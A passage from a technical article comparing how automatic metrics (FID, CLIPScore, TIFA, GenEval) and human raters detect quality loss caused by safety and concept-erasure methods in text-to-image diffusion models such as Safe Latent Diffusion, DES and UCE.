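Schramowski and colleagues generated 30,000 images from COCO captions at each setting to compute the automatic scores. Their CLIP score is a distance, so lower is better.

The human study used DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts for comparing text-to-image models. Each setting had ten images per prompt, or 2,000 in total, each paired with the original model's image. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw 25 random pairs at a time and answered either "Which image is of higher quality?" or "Which image better represents the displayed text caption?" They could also say they were indifferent. Three people judged every pair, giving 6,000 judgements per question at each setting. The paper doesn't state how many different people took part.

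| Setting | FID | CLIP distance | Quality: safe image better or equal | Text match: safe image better or equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.43 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Weak | 15.81 | 0.75 | 63.70% | 60.88% |
| Medium | 16.90 | 0.75 | 62.37% | 59.45% |
| Strong | 18.28 | 0.76 | 63.13% | 59.62% |
| Max | 18.76 | 0.76 | 63.60% | 60.58% |

FID rose at every step, by 30 percent in total, while the raters' answers hardly changed. The CLIP distance also stayed almost flat, consistent with the raters' answers on text match. But it is rounded to two decimals, so a change from 0.75 to 0.76 could be anything from almost nothing to almost 0.02. Rounding could therefore hide a change like the one in the earlier example, where leaving the boxer out of a tenth of the images lowered the average raw cosine by only about 0.004.

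The rater percentages count ties together with preferences for the safe image. Subtracting them from 100 gives the share who preferred the original image, which was 36 to 38 percent for quality and 39 to 41 percent for text match. Whether more raters preferred the safe image depends on the number of ties. At the weak setting, more raters preferred the safe images on quality only if fewer than about 27 percent of the answers were "indifferent". With 40 percent ties, about 24 percent would have preferred the safe image and 36 percent the original.

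Schramowski and colleagues also analyzed the three answers separately. They report that as the steering got stronger, raters moved from indifference to preferring the safe images, and that this trend was much weaker for text match. They conclude that safety did not sacrifice quality or text alignment. They attribute the trend to more positive sentiment in the steered images, such as happy pets. If so, the raters behaved similarly to HPSv3, which tends to score happy faces higher regardless of the prompt. Raters can prefer a picture of a happier dog on quality even when the dog is no better drawn, and that preference could offset some real damage elsewhere in the picture.

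### Did the COCO captions trigger the steering?

With the weak setting, the steering starts even on COCO captions about kitchens and buses, because the rule doesn't check the prompt. It compares two estimates at each position, and for a kitchen the prompt's estimate will fall below the unsafe one at many positions by chance, which is enough when the threshold is zero. If the steering had stayed off, the scores would show only that an inactive intervention is harmless.

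At the max setting, the threshold of 1.0 is so high that the steering acts almost everywhere, from the first step. With $\mu = 1$ and momentum left aside, the guidance formula becomes

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$$

so the program pushes every image, including the kitchens, away from the list of unwanted content. The steady rise in FID suggests that the COCO images did change at all four settings. With 30,000 images per setting, sampling error is an unlikely explanation.

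The captions therefore tested the steering, but not on the prompts where it is most likely to harm image quality, because hardly any captions come close to blood, weapons or bare skin. DrawBench is harder than COCO in other ways, such as counting and unusual combinations of objects, but it isn't designed to test borderline cases of a safety policy either.

### Could the raters have noticed a loss of variety?

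The raters saw one safe image and one original at a time. If the steering gives every dog the same cheerful expression, each image can still look good, and the raters won't see that the dogs all look alike. FID might detect this loss of variety through its covariance term.

So FID may have registered a real cost that the raters could not see, or a harmless shift in mood or style away from COCO's snapshots. We can't tell which explanation is right because the two sets of results come from different prompts. The study already had ten images per prompt at each setting. Showing raters all ten beside the original ten and asking which set was more varied would have tested the first explanation directly.

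Pairwise comparison can also miss errors in detail. Raters spent an average of about 19 seconds per pair and may well overlook a wrong count at that speed. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes tests that explicitly verify objects, attributes, counts and spatial relations.

### Other studies with human raters

Studies in which people rate a generator's images before and after a safety change seem to be rare, but three later ones are useful for comparison. *Focus-N-Fix* (Xing, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested Safe Latent Diffusion again, alongside methods that fine-tune the model or steer it with a classifier. *ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted Safe Latent Diffusion to a newer type of generator. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) studied concept erasure.

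| Study | Raters | What they compared | Prompts | Automatic scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues | Three per pair | 2,000 pairs per setting and question | General | FID and CLIP, on other prompts |
| Xing and colleagues | 11 per prompt | 100 prompts per method | Neutral, but leading to sexualised images | No FID or CLIPScore |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 | 20 groups of images, seven methods | Nudity, violence, characters, art styles | FID and CLIPScore, on other prompts |
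| Amara and colleagues | 11 | About 50 pairs per method | Concepts related to the erased one | CLIP and two learned measures, no FID |

None of the four gives an FID or average CLIPScore for the images that people rated, so any disagreement between raters and scores could come from a difference in prompts.

### Prompts close to the unwanted content

Xing and colleagues chose non-sexual prompts, such as "Men at the beach", for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces sexualised pictures. Raters compared each method's image with the original model's and scored it +1, 0 or −1 separately for safety, visual defects and text match.

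Safe Latent Diffusion averaged +0.439 for safety and +0.092 for defects, the best defect result of the five methods. Its average for text match was −0.081, so the original image received about eight more votes per hundred than the safe one. Xing and colleagues attribute this to how much the method changes the picture. For example, when a prompt asked for a surreal female body made of liquid, the safe image no longer matched "female body" well.

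The averages don't show how often images for individual prompts got worse. Xing and colleagues counted a prompt as worse when the original image won by at least three votes. By that count, Safe Latent Diffusion had worse text match, more defects or both on 41 percent of prompts. Some of these cases are noise. If 11 raters flipped coins, the original would win by at least three votes on 27 percent of prompts for each question. But the same count gave 26 percent for their own method, which changes only the problematic part of an image, and 52 percent for DRaFT, which fine-tunes the whole model to please a safety classifier.

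This result may not contradict the DrawBench study, and the raters in the two studies may differ less than the papers' summaries do. For example, if 32 percent of the answers on text match favored the safe image, 40 percent favored the original and 28 percent were ties, the safe image would be rated "better or equal" about 60 percent of the time and still have a net loss similar to the one in the DrawBench study.

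Xing and colleagues collected some automatic measures on the rated prompts, but only for DRaFT and their own method. These measures compare each new image with the original model's image for the same prompt. On LPIPS, which is zero for identical images, DRaFT's images differed from the originals by 0.60 and those of Xing and colleagues' method by 0.16. Text match fell by 0.146 for DRaFT and rose by 0.004 for the other method. Two methods are too few to show that LPIPS predicts raters' judgments, and a large change can also be an improvement. Still, LPIPS is easy to compute, and it uses the pairing of images that FID ignores.

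### A study in which FID agreed with people

Wang and colleagues worked with Infinity, a generator that starts with a tiny version of the picture and refines it at increasing sizes. Ten raters compared each method's images with the unmodified model's and scored them from 1 to 5 for naturalness, among other criteria. With 20 groups of images, the highest possible total was 1,000.

| Method | Naturalness | FID | CLIPScore (×100) |
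|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleErasure | 795 | 2.91 | 30.68 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 748 | 4.19 | 30.54 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 701 | 5.58 | 30.44 |
| ESD-u | 676 | 6.41 | 30.60 |
| ESD-x | 621 | 8.81 | 29.87 |
| RECE | 607 | 21.59 | 30.16 |
| UCE | 590 | 13.51 | 30.56 |

FID ranks the methods in the same order as the raters, except that it swaps the last two. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.96. CLIPScore's correlation with the raters' ranking is 0.43, mainly because UCE scores well on CLIPScore but the raters ranked it last.

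This is the best result for FID in any of these studies, and the setting helps to explain it. The table has no FID for the unmodified model, and the other values are very low, so the reference set probably consisted of that model's own images instead of photographs. FID would then measure how far each intervention moved the model's images from the originals. The raters also saw the original image, which may have led them to reward similarity to it. The sample was small, with seven methods and ten raters, and one of the methods was the researchers' own. But FID and the raters agreed even though the raters judged images of unsafe or erased content and the FIDs came from 10,000 COCO captions.

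### Damage that CLIP missed

Amara and colleagues erased one concept, such as "cat", and looked at images of related concepts, such as tigers. Their 11 raters, all from the researchers' own institution, compared pairs of images from the original and edited models. The raters judged the original model's images to be better in overall quality and less distorted. They also preferred the original model on text match, but their answers were closer to neutral for UCE, one of the two methods they rated.

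RAHF, a learned measure that Google researchers trained on flaws people had marked in generated images, showed the same damage. After UCE erased "cat", the score for freedom from visual defects fell from 87.7 to 72.4, and the aesthetic score from 80.9 to 73.8. CLIP showed much less damage when the team used it to check whether images of visually similar concepts still had the right subject. Its average accuracy over ten erased concepts fell only from 85.0 to 82.7 percent. A distorted tiger is still recognisable as a tiger, so CLIP could identify the subject correctly without detecting the flaws that bothered the raters.

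Another small test of the same erasure, in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), also covered the rest of the scene. Three raters judged 20 images from the original model and 20 from the edited one, all made from prompts that included a cat. The cat was recognisable in 18 of the original model's images and one of the edited model's. The other objects and the setting matched the prompt in 18 of the original model's images and 17 of the edited model's, and the relations between things matched in 17 and 16 respectively. This suggests the erasure did little damage to the rest of the scene, though a moderate loss could easily go undetected with 20 images per model.

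Some human studies of erasure don't measure quality. For *SPEED* (2025), 30 people on Mechanical Turk voted only on whether characters such as Snoopy had disappeared.

### Safety tuning with preference data

Developers can also fine-tune a model on pairs of images to make it more likely to generate the preferred image in each pair. AlignGuard does this with pairs of harmful and safe images. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation* that this training makes the model give up quality for safety. Their method, T2I-SPO, selects the image with the higher PickScore after subtracting 0.15 times an estimate of how harmful the image is.

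They then tested the tuned models on safe prompts from three collections. The table that presents the results as human preferences contains only automatic scores, including these:

| Prompts | Model | Aesthetic predictor | ImageReward | CLIPScore (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.43 | 0.161 | 27.5 |
| | AlignGuard | 5.47 | −0.106 | 25.9 |
| | T2I-SPO | 5.47 | 0.282 | 27.0 |
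| HPD | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.60 | 0.130 | 29.4 |
| | AlignGuard | 5.63 | −0.080 | 27.6 |
| | T2I-SPO | 5.60 | 0.233 | 28.8 |
| DrawBench | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.22 | −0.014 | 26.8 |
| | AlignGuard | 5.28 | −0.168 | 26.0 |
| | T2I-SPO | 5.27 | 0.032 | 26.5 |

On all three collections, AlignGuard's aesthetic score went up while its ImageReward and CLIPScore went down. A paper that reported only the aesthetic score could call the tuning a small improvement. By ImageReward's formula, people would choose the untuned model's image about 57 percent of the time on the Pick-a-Pic prompts. The simplest explanation is that AlignGuard's images are attractive but follow the prompt less well, which the aesthetic predictor doesn't measure.

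T2I-SPO is harder to judge. Its ImageReward is higher than the untuned model's on every collection, but its CLIPScore is lower. PickScore can't resolve this, because Ruan and colleagues used it to choose the training pairs. ImageReward is more independent, but it was trained on similar human choices and may share some of PickScore's biases. T2I-SPO's training could have improved the pictures or only raised their scores on preference models, and human raters would be needed to tell which.

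## Eight safety methods re-scored with question-answering tests

T2I-SPO raised ImageReward and lowered CLIPScore, but neither score shows which details of the prompts the images got right. Question-answering tests check the details one at a time. A program breaks the prompt into small questions, such as "Is the dog wet?", and a vision model answers them by looking at the image. In *The Illusion of High Utility*, Yousaf and colleagues tested eight published safety methods with TIFA, which works this way, and GenEval, which uses an object detector instead of questions. The developers of those methods had relied mostly on FID and CLIPScore. Yousaf and colleagues conclude that these two scores miss much of the damage. Their results support this for FID but much less for CLIPScore.

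### How TIFA and GenEval work

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, use the example prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean". The language model GPT-3 picks out the prompt's elements, assigns each to one of 12 categories, and writes two questions about each. The correct answer is "yes" to the first question and the element itself to the second.

| Element | Category | First question | Second question |
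|---|---|---|---|
| dog | animal | Is this a dog? | What animal is in the picture? |
| wet | attribute | Is the dog wet? | Is the dog wet or dry? |
| standing | activity | Is the dog standing? | What is the dog doing? |
| beach | location | Is this a beach? | What type of place is this? |
| next to | spatial | Is the dog next to the ocean? | Is the dog next to or in the ocean? |
| ocean | location | Is there an ocean? | What type of place is this? |

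"What type of place is this?" appears twice with different expected answers, so GPT-3's questions need checking. A second language model answers each question from the prompt alone, and the program drops the questions on which the two models disagree. A vision model then answers the remaining $N$ questions from the image, and the score is the share it gets right:

$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{answer}_i = \text{expected answer}_i]$$

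If all twelve questions survived and the image showed a dry dog on the right beach, the score would be 10/12, or 0.83.

TIFA's standard benchmark has 4,081 prompts, about half of them COCO captions, and 25,829 questions. Hu and colleagues had people rate how well 800 images matched their prompts. The Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIPScore.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is narrower but stricter. It fills templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]" to make 553 prompts. An object detector finds the objects in each image, and the program compares their number and positions with the prompt. To check colours, it cuts each object out of its background and asks CLIP which colour name fits best. An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt. On 1,200 images, GenEval agreed with human annotators 83 percent of the time,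 while two annotators agreed with each other 88 percent of the time. CLIPScore reached 80 percent with the best pass mark chosen for each task, but it was 22 points behind GenEval on counting.

The all-or-nothing rule makes losses look larger than partial credit does. Suppose a model draws each of two requested objects correctly 90 percent of the time, independently, so both are right in 81 percent of images. If a safety edit reduces the rate for each object to 80 percent, both are right in 64 percent. A partial-credit score falls by 11 percent, and an all-or-nothing score by 21 percent.

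### The scores

Yousaf and colleagues ran every method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same guidance scale. They computed FID and CLIPScore on images from 10,000 COCO prompts, and TIFA on one image for each of its prompts. They used four of GenEval's six tasks, leaving out relative position and giving two objects different colours because the unmodified model was already very poor at both.

DES, AdvUnlearn, SafeCLIP and its successor SafeRCLIP retrain the text encoder. STEREO, RECE and MACE edit other parts of the model. Safe Latent Diffusion, used here at its medium setting, steers the image as it forms. The attacks column gives the share of prompts that still produced nudity, averaged over five sets of sexual or adversarial prompts.

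| Model | Successful attacks | FID | CLIPScore (×100) | TIFA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 67.6% | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 59.8% | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 58.4 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 46.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 54.2 |
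| MACE | 7.4% | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 36.2 |
| SafeRCLIP | 35.1% | 32.31 | 22.4 | 60.7 | 39.5 |
| SafeCLIP | 38.1% | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1 | 39.1 |

All eight methods lower TIFA and GenEval scores. RECE and Safe Latent Diffusion lower TIFA the least, but they also leave the model fairly easy to attack, so DES looks like the best compromise.

DES is also the paper's main example of a hidden loss of quality. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) introduced DES to change where the text encoder places unsafe prompts. For each unsafe prompt in the training data, DES finds the safe prompt with the least similar vector and subtracts a "nudity" vector from that vector. The encoder then learns to map the unsafe prompt to the result while keeping safe prompts near their original positions. Training takes 90 seconds.

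On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Ahn and Jung found that DES improved FID from 16.57 to 15.44 and lowered CLIPScore from 26.46 to 25.52. They described both scores as close to the original model's. Yousaf and colleagues found almost the same changes on version 1.4, where FID improved by 1.00 and CLIPScore fell by 1.0. But their TIFA score fell 6.2 percent, from 76.3 to 71.6, and on questions about food it fell 15 percent, from 84.1 to 71.1.

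The 13-point drop on food questions is unlikely to be chance. The benchmark has 911 of these questions, so the drop would be more than six standard errors if their answers were independent. Food accounts for only 3.5 percent of all questions, so even a severe loss there barely changes the overall TIFA score. TIFA's average can hide rare failures too, although its categories make them easier to find.

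### Was the loss invisible to CLIPScore?

DES's one-point loss in CLIPScore is large compared with the differences in the earlier experiment on filtered training data, where six models trained on different versions of the data scored 26.0 or 26.1. The loss is about ten times the difference between those models. It's also far larger than sampling error, which would be about 0.04 points for 10,000 images, based on the earlier estimate.

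CLIPScore therefore did detect a loss, which Ahn and Jung judged minor. They had no agreed scale to guide them. In the same paper, they treated 25.52 as close to the original but called a competing method's score of 24.78 highly degraded.

We can also check whether the scores put the nine models in the same order. For $n$ models, if $d$ is the difference between a model's ranks on two scores, Spearman's correlation is

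$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

CLIPScore and TIFA rank the models in the same order, except that CLIPScore ties DES with Safe Latent Diffusion for third place, while TIFA puts Safe Latent Diffusion third and DES fourth. The two rankings therefore differ by half a place for each of these models, so $\sum d^2 = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1 - 3/720 = 0.996$. For FID and TIFA, $\sum d^2 = 24$ and $\rho = 0.80$.

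| | TIFA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.996 | 0.88 |
| FID | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| TIFA | – | 0.88 |

CLIPScore agrees with TIFA more closely than GenEval does, even though TIFA and GenEval are the two detailed tests. FID misranks mainly two models, placing DES above the unmodified model and Safe Latent Diffusion sixth instead of third. FID is therefore misleading about whether a safety method made the model worse, which is the question a safety paper most needs to answer.

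The figures for SafeCLIP are less certain than the others. Ahn and Jung measured an FID of 17.49 and a CLIPScore of 25.73 for it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 33.40 and 22.3 in the table above. The small difference between versions 1.4 and 1.5 is unlikely to explain the gap, so the two teams probably implemented the method differently. Without SafeCLIP and SafeRCLIP, CLIPScore's correlation with TIFA stays at 0.99, but FID's falls to 0.57, so much of FID's apparent agreement with TIFA came from these two models, which scored very badly on everything.

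### How large each score makes the loss look

Percentages make the losses look smaller on CLIPScore than on the other two tests, at least for most methods.

| Method | Fall in CLIPScore | Fall in TIFA | Fall in GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| DES | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| STEREO | 7% | 8% | 23% |
| AdvUnlearn | 10% | 17% | 11% |
| MACE | 10% | 18% | 40% |
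| SafeRCLIP | 15% | 20% | 35% |
| SafeCLIP | 16% | 21% | 36% |

The 10 percent drop in MACE's CLIPScore gives little indication of how much more often it fails GenEval's prompts. When prompts asked for two objects, the unmodified model drew both in 34.9 percent of images and MACE in only 8.8 percent.

But these percentages depend on which score counts as zero on each scale. Unrelated images and captions usually still have a positive cosine, so CLIPScore never gets near zero in practice. TIFA doesn't either, because a vision model can guess some answers correctly. Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024) estimated in *What makes a good metric?* that guessing gives about 43 on COCO prompts with their version of TIFA. If 43 counts as zero, MACE loses about 41 percent on TIFA instead of 18.

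A straight line fitted to the nine models gives 4.1 TIFA points for each CLIPScore point. DES lost one CLIPScore point and 4.7 TIFA points, close to what the line predicts. The conversion may not carry over to other generators. When Ross and colleagues compared four generators on COCO prompts, CLIPScore ranged from 28.9 to 31.7 and TIFA from 64.7 to 85.3, or about 7 TIFA points for each CLIPScore point.

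Their four generators also ranked in the same order on CLIPScore, TIFA and two other tests that use generated questions. On individual images, though, the correlation between CLIPScore and the question-based tests was generally low.

Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, tested individual images more directly. They collected 165 prompts, each with images sorted by number of errors, and checked whether each score fell as the errors increased. CLIPScore's Spearman correlation averaged 0.71, and TIFA's ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 with six different vision models (a seventh, Fuyu, did much worse). On the harder images, where a generator had made errors without being prompted to, CLIPScore's correlation was 0.69 and those of the same six versions of TIFA ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. The team concluded that the more elaborate tests did not significantly outperform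 CLIPScore.

This seems to conflict with CLIP's tendency to treat sentences as bags of words. The likely explanation is that the most damaging safety methods lose whole objects as well as the relations between them, and CLIPScore does respond to missing objects. MACE drew none of the requested objects in 19 percent of GenEval's images, compared with 2 percent for the unmodified model.

### Why a safer text encoder might follow prompts less well

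Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage from methods like DES to the text encoder. The image network can distinguish two prompts only if the encoder gives them different vectors. In their example, the original encoder places "three dogs" nearest to "three golden retrievers", "two golden retrievers" a little further away, and "cat" far off. If safety training squeezes the vectors together or moves "cat" near "three golden retrievers", the image network gets a less precise instruction.

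They measure the squeezing with the spread of $B$ harmless prompts, after scaling each vector $z_i$ to length 1. With $\bar z$ as the average vector,

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z_i - \bar z\|^2 = 1 - \|\bar z\|^2, \qquad R_s = \frac{S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}$$

The second expression for $S$ follows because the vectors have length 1. $S$ also equals 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of prompts, including each prompt paired with itself. If the average cosine was 0.5 before safety training, the spread was 0.5. A ratio $R_s$ of 0.8 reduces the spread to 0.4, so the average cosine rises to 0.6 and the prompts have become more alike to the image network.

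Prompts can also change places without the overall spread changing. To detect this, the researchers list each prompt's $K$ nearest neighbours before and after training and compute the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J_i = \frac{|\mathcal N_i^{\text{before}} \cap \mathcal N_i^{\text{after}}|}{|\mathcal N_i^{\text{before}} \cup \mathcal N_i^{\text{after}}|}$$

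If a prompt keeps three of its five neighbours, the two lists contain seven different prompts, so $J_i = 3/7$, or 0.43. DES averages 0.52, so a typical prompt keeps about two thirds of its neighbours.

For DES, the researchers computed both measures for each of TIFA's categories and compared them with the category's drop in TIFA score. The correlation was −0.86 for the spread ratio and −0.90 for the Jaccard similarity, so categories whose vectors moved more tended to have larger drops. Food had the lowest spread ratio (0.68) and the largest drop.

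These correlations are strong, but they come from only eleven categories of one method, and a single extreme category such as food can have a large influence on them. Some of the other categories are also noisy. TIFA has only 69 questions about shape, so RECE's apparent improvement on shape from 58.0 to 66.7 amounts to six more right answers.

One guess is that training against nudity damages food in particular because many food prompts are among the safe prompts least similar to the unsafe ones. DES would then move unsafe prompts into the part of the embedding space where food prompts are, and crowd it. Ahn and Jung's training data could confirm or rule this out.

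Yousaf and colleagues provide better evidence for the explanation by changing the vectors on purpose. They added two penalties to DES's training, one for shrinking the spread and one for disturbing the similarities between neighbouring prompts. They call the version with both penalties SAGE.

| Model | Successful attacks | FID | CLIPScore (×100) | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 67.6% | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
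| DES | 1.0% | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| DES + spread penalty | 1.1% | 15.74 | 26.2 | 74.5 |
| DES + neighbour penalty | 1.7% | 15.99 | 26.2 | 76.0 |
| SAGE (both penalties) | 1.2% | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 |

Each penalty recovers most of the lost TIFA score, which suggests that the arrangement of the vectors matters. A simpler explanation could be that any penalty for moving away from the original encoder would help. Distinguishing between the two would require comparing SAGE with a version of DES that stays equally close to the original encoder without specifically protecting spread or neighbours.

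The explanation also can't account for every method in the study. Yousaf and colleagues note that their approach doesn't apply to methods that leave the text vectors unchanged. MACE, which had the largest loss on GenEval, does not retrain the encoder, so at least part of its damage must arise elsewhere.

### Close variants and rounded scores

The same table shows where CLIPScore is less reliable. The version with only the spread penalty and the version with only the neighbour penalty both have a CLIPScore of 26.2, but their TIFA scores are 74.5 and 76.0. SAGE has a higher CLIPScore than the neighbour-only version but a lower TIFA score. The spread-only version has the best FID of the three and the lowest TIFA score.

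TIFA may also be too imprecise for these close comparisons. Suppose the scores of individual prompts have a standard deviation of 25 points. With one image for each of 4,081 prompts, the average then has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the difference between two models has a standard error of up to 0.55. SAGE scores 0.6 points lower than the neighbour-only version, which could well be due to chance, but the 1.5-point gap between the two single-penalty versions is less likely to be chance.

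Rounding makes CLIPScore even less sensitive, as it did for Safe Latent Diffusion. Yousaf and colleagues reported raw CLIPScores to two decimals, and the unmodified model and DES both scored 0.31. They also ran T2I-CompBench++, another detailed benchmark, on which DES lowered the score for giving objects the right colours from 0.37 to 0.31 and the score for prompts that combine several requirements from 0.31 to 0.27.

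The researchers also argue that CLIPScore misses category-specific damage because the average CLIPScore of DES's images is close to 0.30 in every TIFA category, including food. But this compares the level of CLIPScore with the change in TIFA. If the unmodified model scored 0.32 on food and 0.30 on everything else, a flat 0.30 after DES would mean that CLIPScore had fallen in the same category as TIFA. The comparison needs the unmodified model's CLIPScore in each category.

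Safety methods probably do more damage on long prompts than on COCO captions. The team sampled 100 harmless prompts with an average length of 66 words and had GPT-4o judge the images. The unmodified model scored 56.1, DES 44.5, STEREO 44.7 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. DES lost about 21 percent, more than three times its relative loss on TIFA. The sample is small and the judge is different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, someone who writes a paragraph describing the boxing match, the medic and the crowd could see a much larger loss than the COCO-based scores suggest.

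### Older generators and automatic judges

The newest generator in Yousaf and colleagues' experiments is Stable Diffusion 2.1, which dates from 2022, as does version 1.4. On version 2.1 they report only TIFA and the success rate of attacks. The unmodified model scored 79.1 on TIFA, AlignGuard 75.9 and SAGE 75.7. Safety methods therefore lower TIFA scores on version 2.1 too, but without FID or CLIPScore for the same models, we can't tell whether the standard metrics would detect the drop. SAGE also loses its quality advantage over AlignGuard on this version, though it blocks far more attacks (12.2 percent succeed, against 36.5 percent).

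Ahn and Jung applied DES to FLUX.1, a much more capable generator from 2024. They report that FID and CLIPScore stayed comparable to the original model's, the same conclusion they reached for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A TIFA test of this version would show whether the hidden loss persists in a newer model.

GenEval would be a poor choice for that test because its object detector, trained on COCO photographs, often rejects correct images from newer generators. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected 23,226 human annotations of images from eight generators and compared them with GenEval's scores. GenEval scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 44.8 percent, close to the human score of 42.5, but it scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a 2025 model, at 75.4 percent when the human score was 93.1.

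GenEval therefore works better on old generators, where its scores agree most closely with human judgments. On a new generator, a safety method could raise the score just by making images look more like COCO photographs, which GenEval's object detector handles better. Kamath and colleagues' replacement, GenEval 2, uses harder prompts, which leave much more room to detect a loss. The best generator they tested got everything right on only 35.8 percent of them.

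TIFA similarly depends on its vision model. Yousaf and colleagues replaced the original models with a recent one, Qwen-3-32B. When Kamath and colleagues tested TIFA on GenEval 2's prompts with a smaller model from the same family, it scored a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 92 percent of the time.

Ross and colleagues found, though, that tests of this kind probably benefit from vision models' tendency to answer "yes". About two thirds of TIFA's questions have only two possible answers, and the expected answer to the standard yes-or-no question is always "yes". A judge with this tendency will miss some of the details that a safety method has removed, so TIFA may understate the loss.

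Neither test measures how good the image looks. The question "Is there a medic?" gets the same answer if the medic has six fingers. *DynEval* (2026), which proposes a competing evaluation model, reports that GenEval often gives high scores to distorted images that people rate poorly, and that TIFA scores also differ substantially from human ratings. DES's FID and TIFA results don't necessarily contradict each other, because its images may have become slightly more like COCO photographs while following their prompts less well.

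Yousaf and colleagues didn't collect any human ratings, so we don't know whether people would notice DES's 4.7-point drop on TIFA. They also had a stake in the choice of test, because they were proposing a method designed to do well on it. A small study could settle the question by showing people each food prompt with an image from the unmodified model and one from DES, and asking which image matches the prompt better.

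## Concept erasure: how the choice of prompts and reference images changes the scores

Replacing CLIPScore with TIFA made the losses from safety methods look larger. Evaluators can also change the results without changing the metric, by using different prompts or, for FID, different reference images. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) varied both on the same erased models, so its results show how much these choices matter.

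### Seven methods and three kinds of prompt

Moon and colleagues erased 33 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon and game characters such as Pikachu, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing scenes). For each method, they made 31 versions of the model, one for each celebrity, style and character and one for all the unsafe content.

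Four of the seven methods are already familiar: Safe Latent Diffusion, ESD, UCE and MACE. Of the others, Ablating Concepts trains the model to respond to the concept's name as it would to a more general phrase, such as "animated character". Selective Amnesia retrains the model on images of a substitute and penalises changes to the weights that matter most for other concepts. Receler adds a small trained module that suppresses the concept.

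The researchers computed FID and two preference scores, ImageReward and PickScore, on 30,000 COCO captions. They also wrote about 10,000 prompts that name each concept, checked how often the concept still appeared, and scored the images with the aesthetic predictor. To look for damage to other concepts, they took the 100 dictionary words that CLIP rated closest to each erased concept, generated ten images per word, and counted how many showed what the word names. The table gives averages that weight the four categories equally.

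| Method | Erased concept still appears | FID (COCO captions) | ImageReward (COCO captions) | Aesthetic score (prompts naming the concept) | Related words drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.9% | 13.2 | 0.172 | 5.34 | 59.2% |
| UCE | 25.0% | 13.8 | 0.193 | 5.34 | 53.5% |
| Ablating Concepts | 30.1% | 14.2 | 0.127 | 5.31 | 52.8% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.8% | 16.6 | 0.077 | 5.30 | 50.2% |
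| Receler | 8.6% | 15.2 | 0.006 | 5.27 | 31.6% |
| MACE | 14.8% | 15.3 | −0.345 | 5.26 | 30.6% |
| ESD | 14.3% | 14.5 | −0.082 | 5.27 | 26.0% |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 32.6 | −0.322 | 5.10 | 13.1% |

FID clearly shows that Selective Amnesia is the most destructive method, but it poorly predicts how much the others damaged related words. ESD's FID is only 1.3 points above the original model's, yet ESD drew fewer than half as many of the related words as the original. Safe Latent Diffusion's FID rose by 3.4 points, but it still drew most of them. Across the seven methods, the Spearman correlation with the last column is 0.68 for FID and 0.89 for ImageReward, though neither figure is precise with so few methods.

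The contrast is sharpest for unsafe content. ESD had a better FID than Safe Latent Diffusion (15.7 against 17.8), but it drew only 12 percent of the related words correctly, compared with 54 percent for Safe Latent Diffusion and 61 percent for the original model. ESD got none of its ten images right for each of "baby", "doll" and "machine", while the original model got ten, ten and eight right.

Receler's FID is probably too high. It was 26.3 for SpongeBob and 25.5 for Stitch, but between 13.3 and 14.5 for the other eight characters. Selective Amnesia has almost exactly the same FID as Receler for SpongeBob and Stitch, and the two methods' ImageReward and PickScore values for those characters nearly match as well. The researchers may have scored the wrong set of images.

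### Why erasing Pikachu damages bananas

UCE shows the mechanism most simply because it solves an equation instead of training the model. Let $c$ be the text vector of the erased concept and $W_{\text{old}}$ a matrix that cross-attention applies to text vectors. UCE looks for a new matrix $W$ that sends $c$ to a harmless output $v^*$ while leaving the outputs for a list of preserved prompts $p_j$ about the same:

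$$\min_W \; \|Wc - v^*\|^2 + \sum_j \|Wp_j - W_{\text{old}}\,p_j\|^2$$

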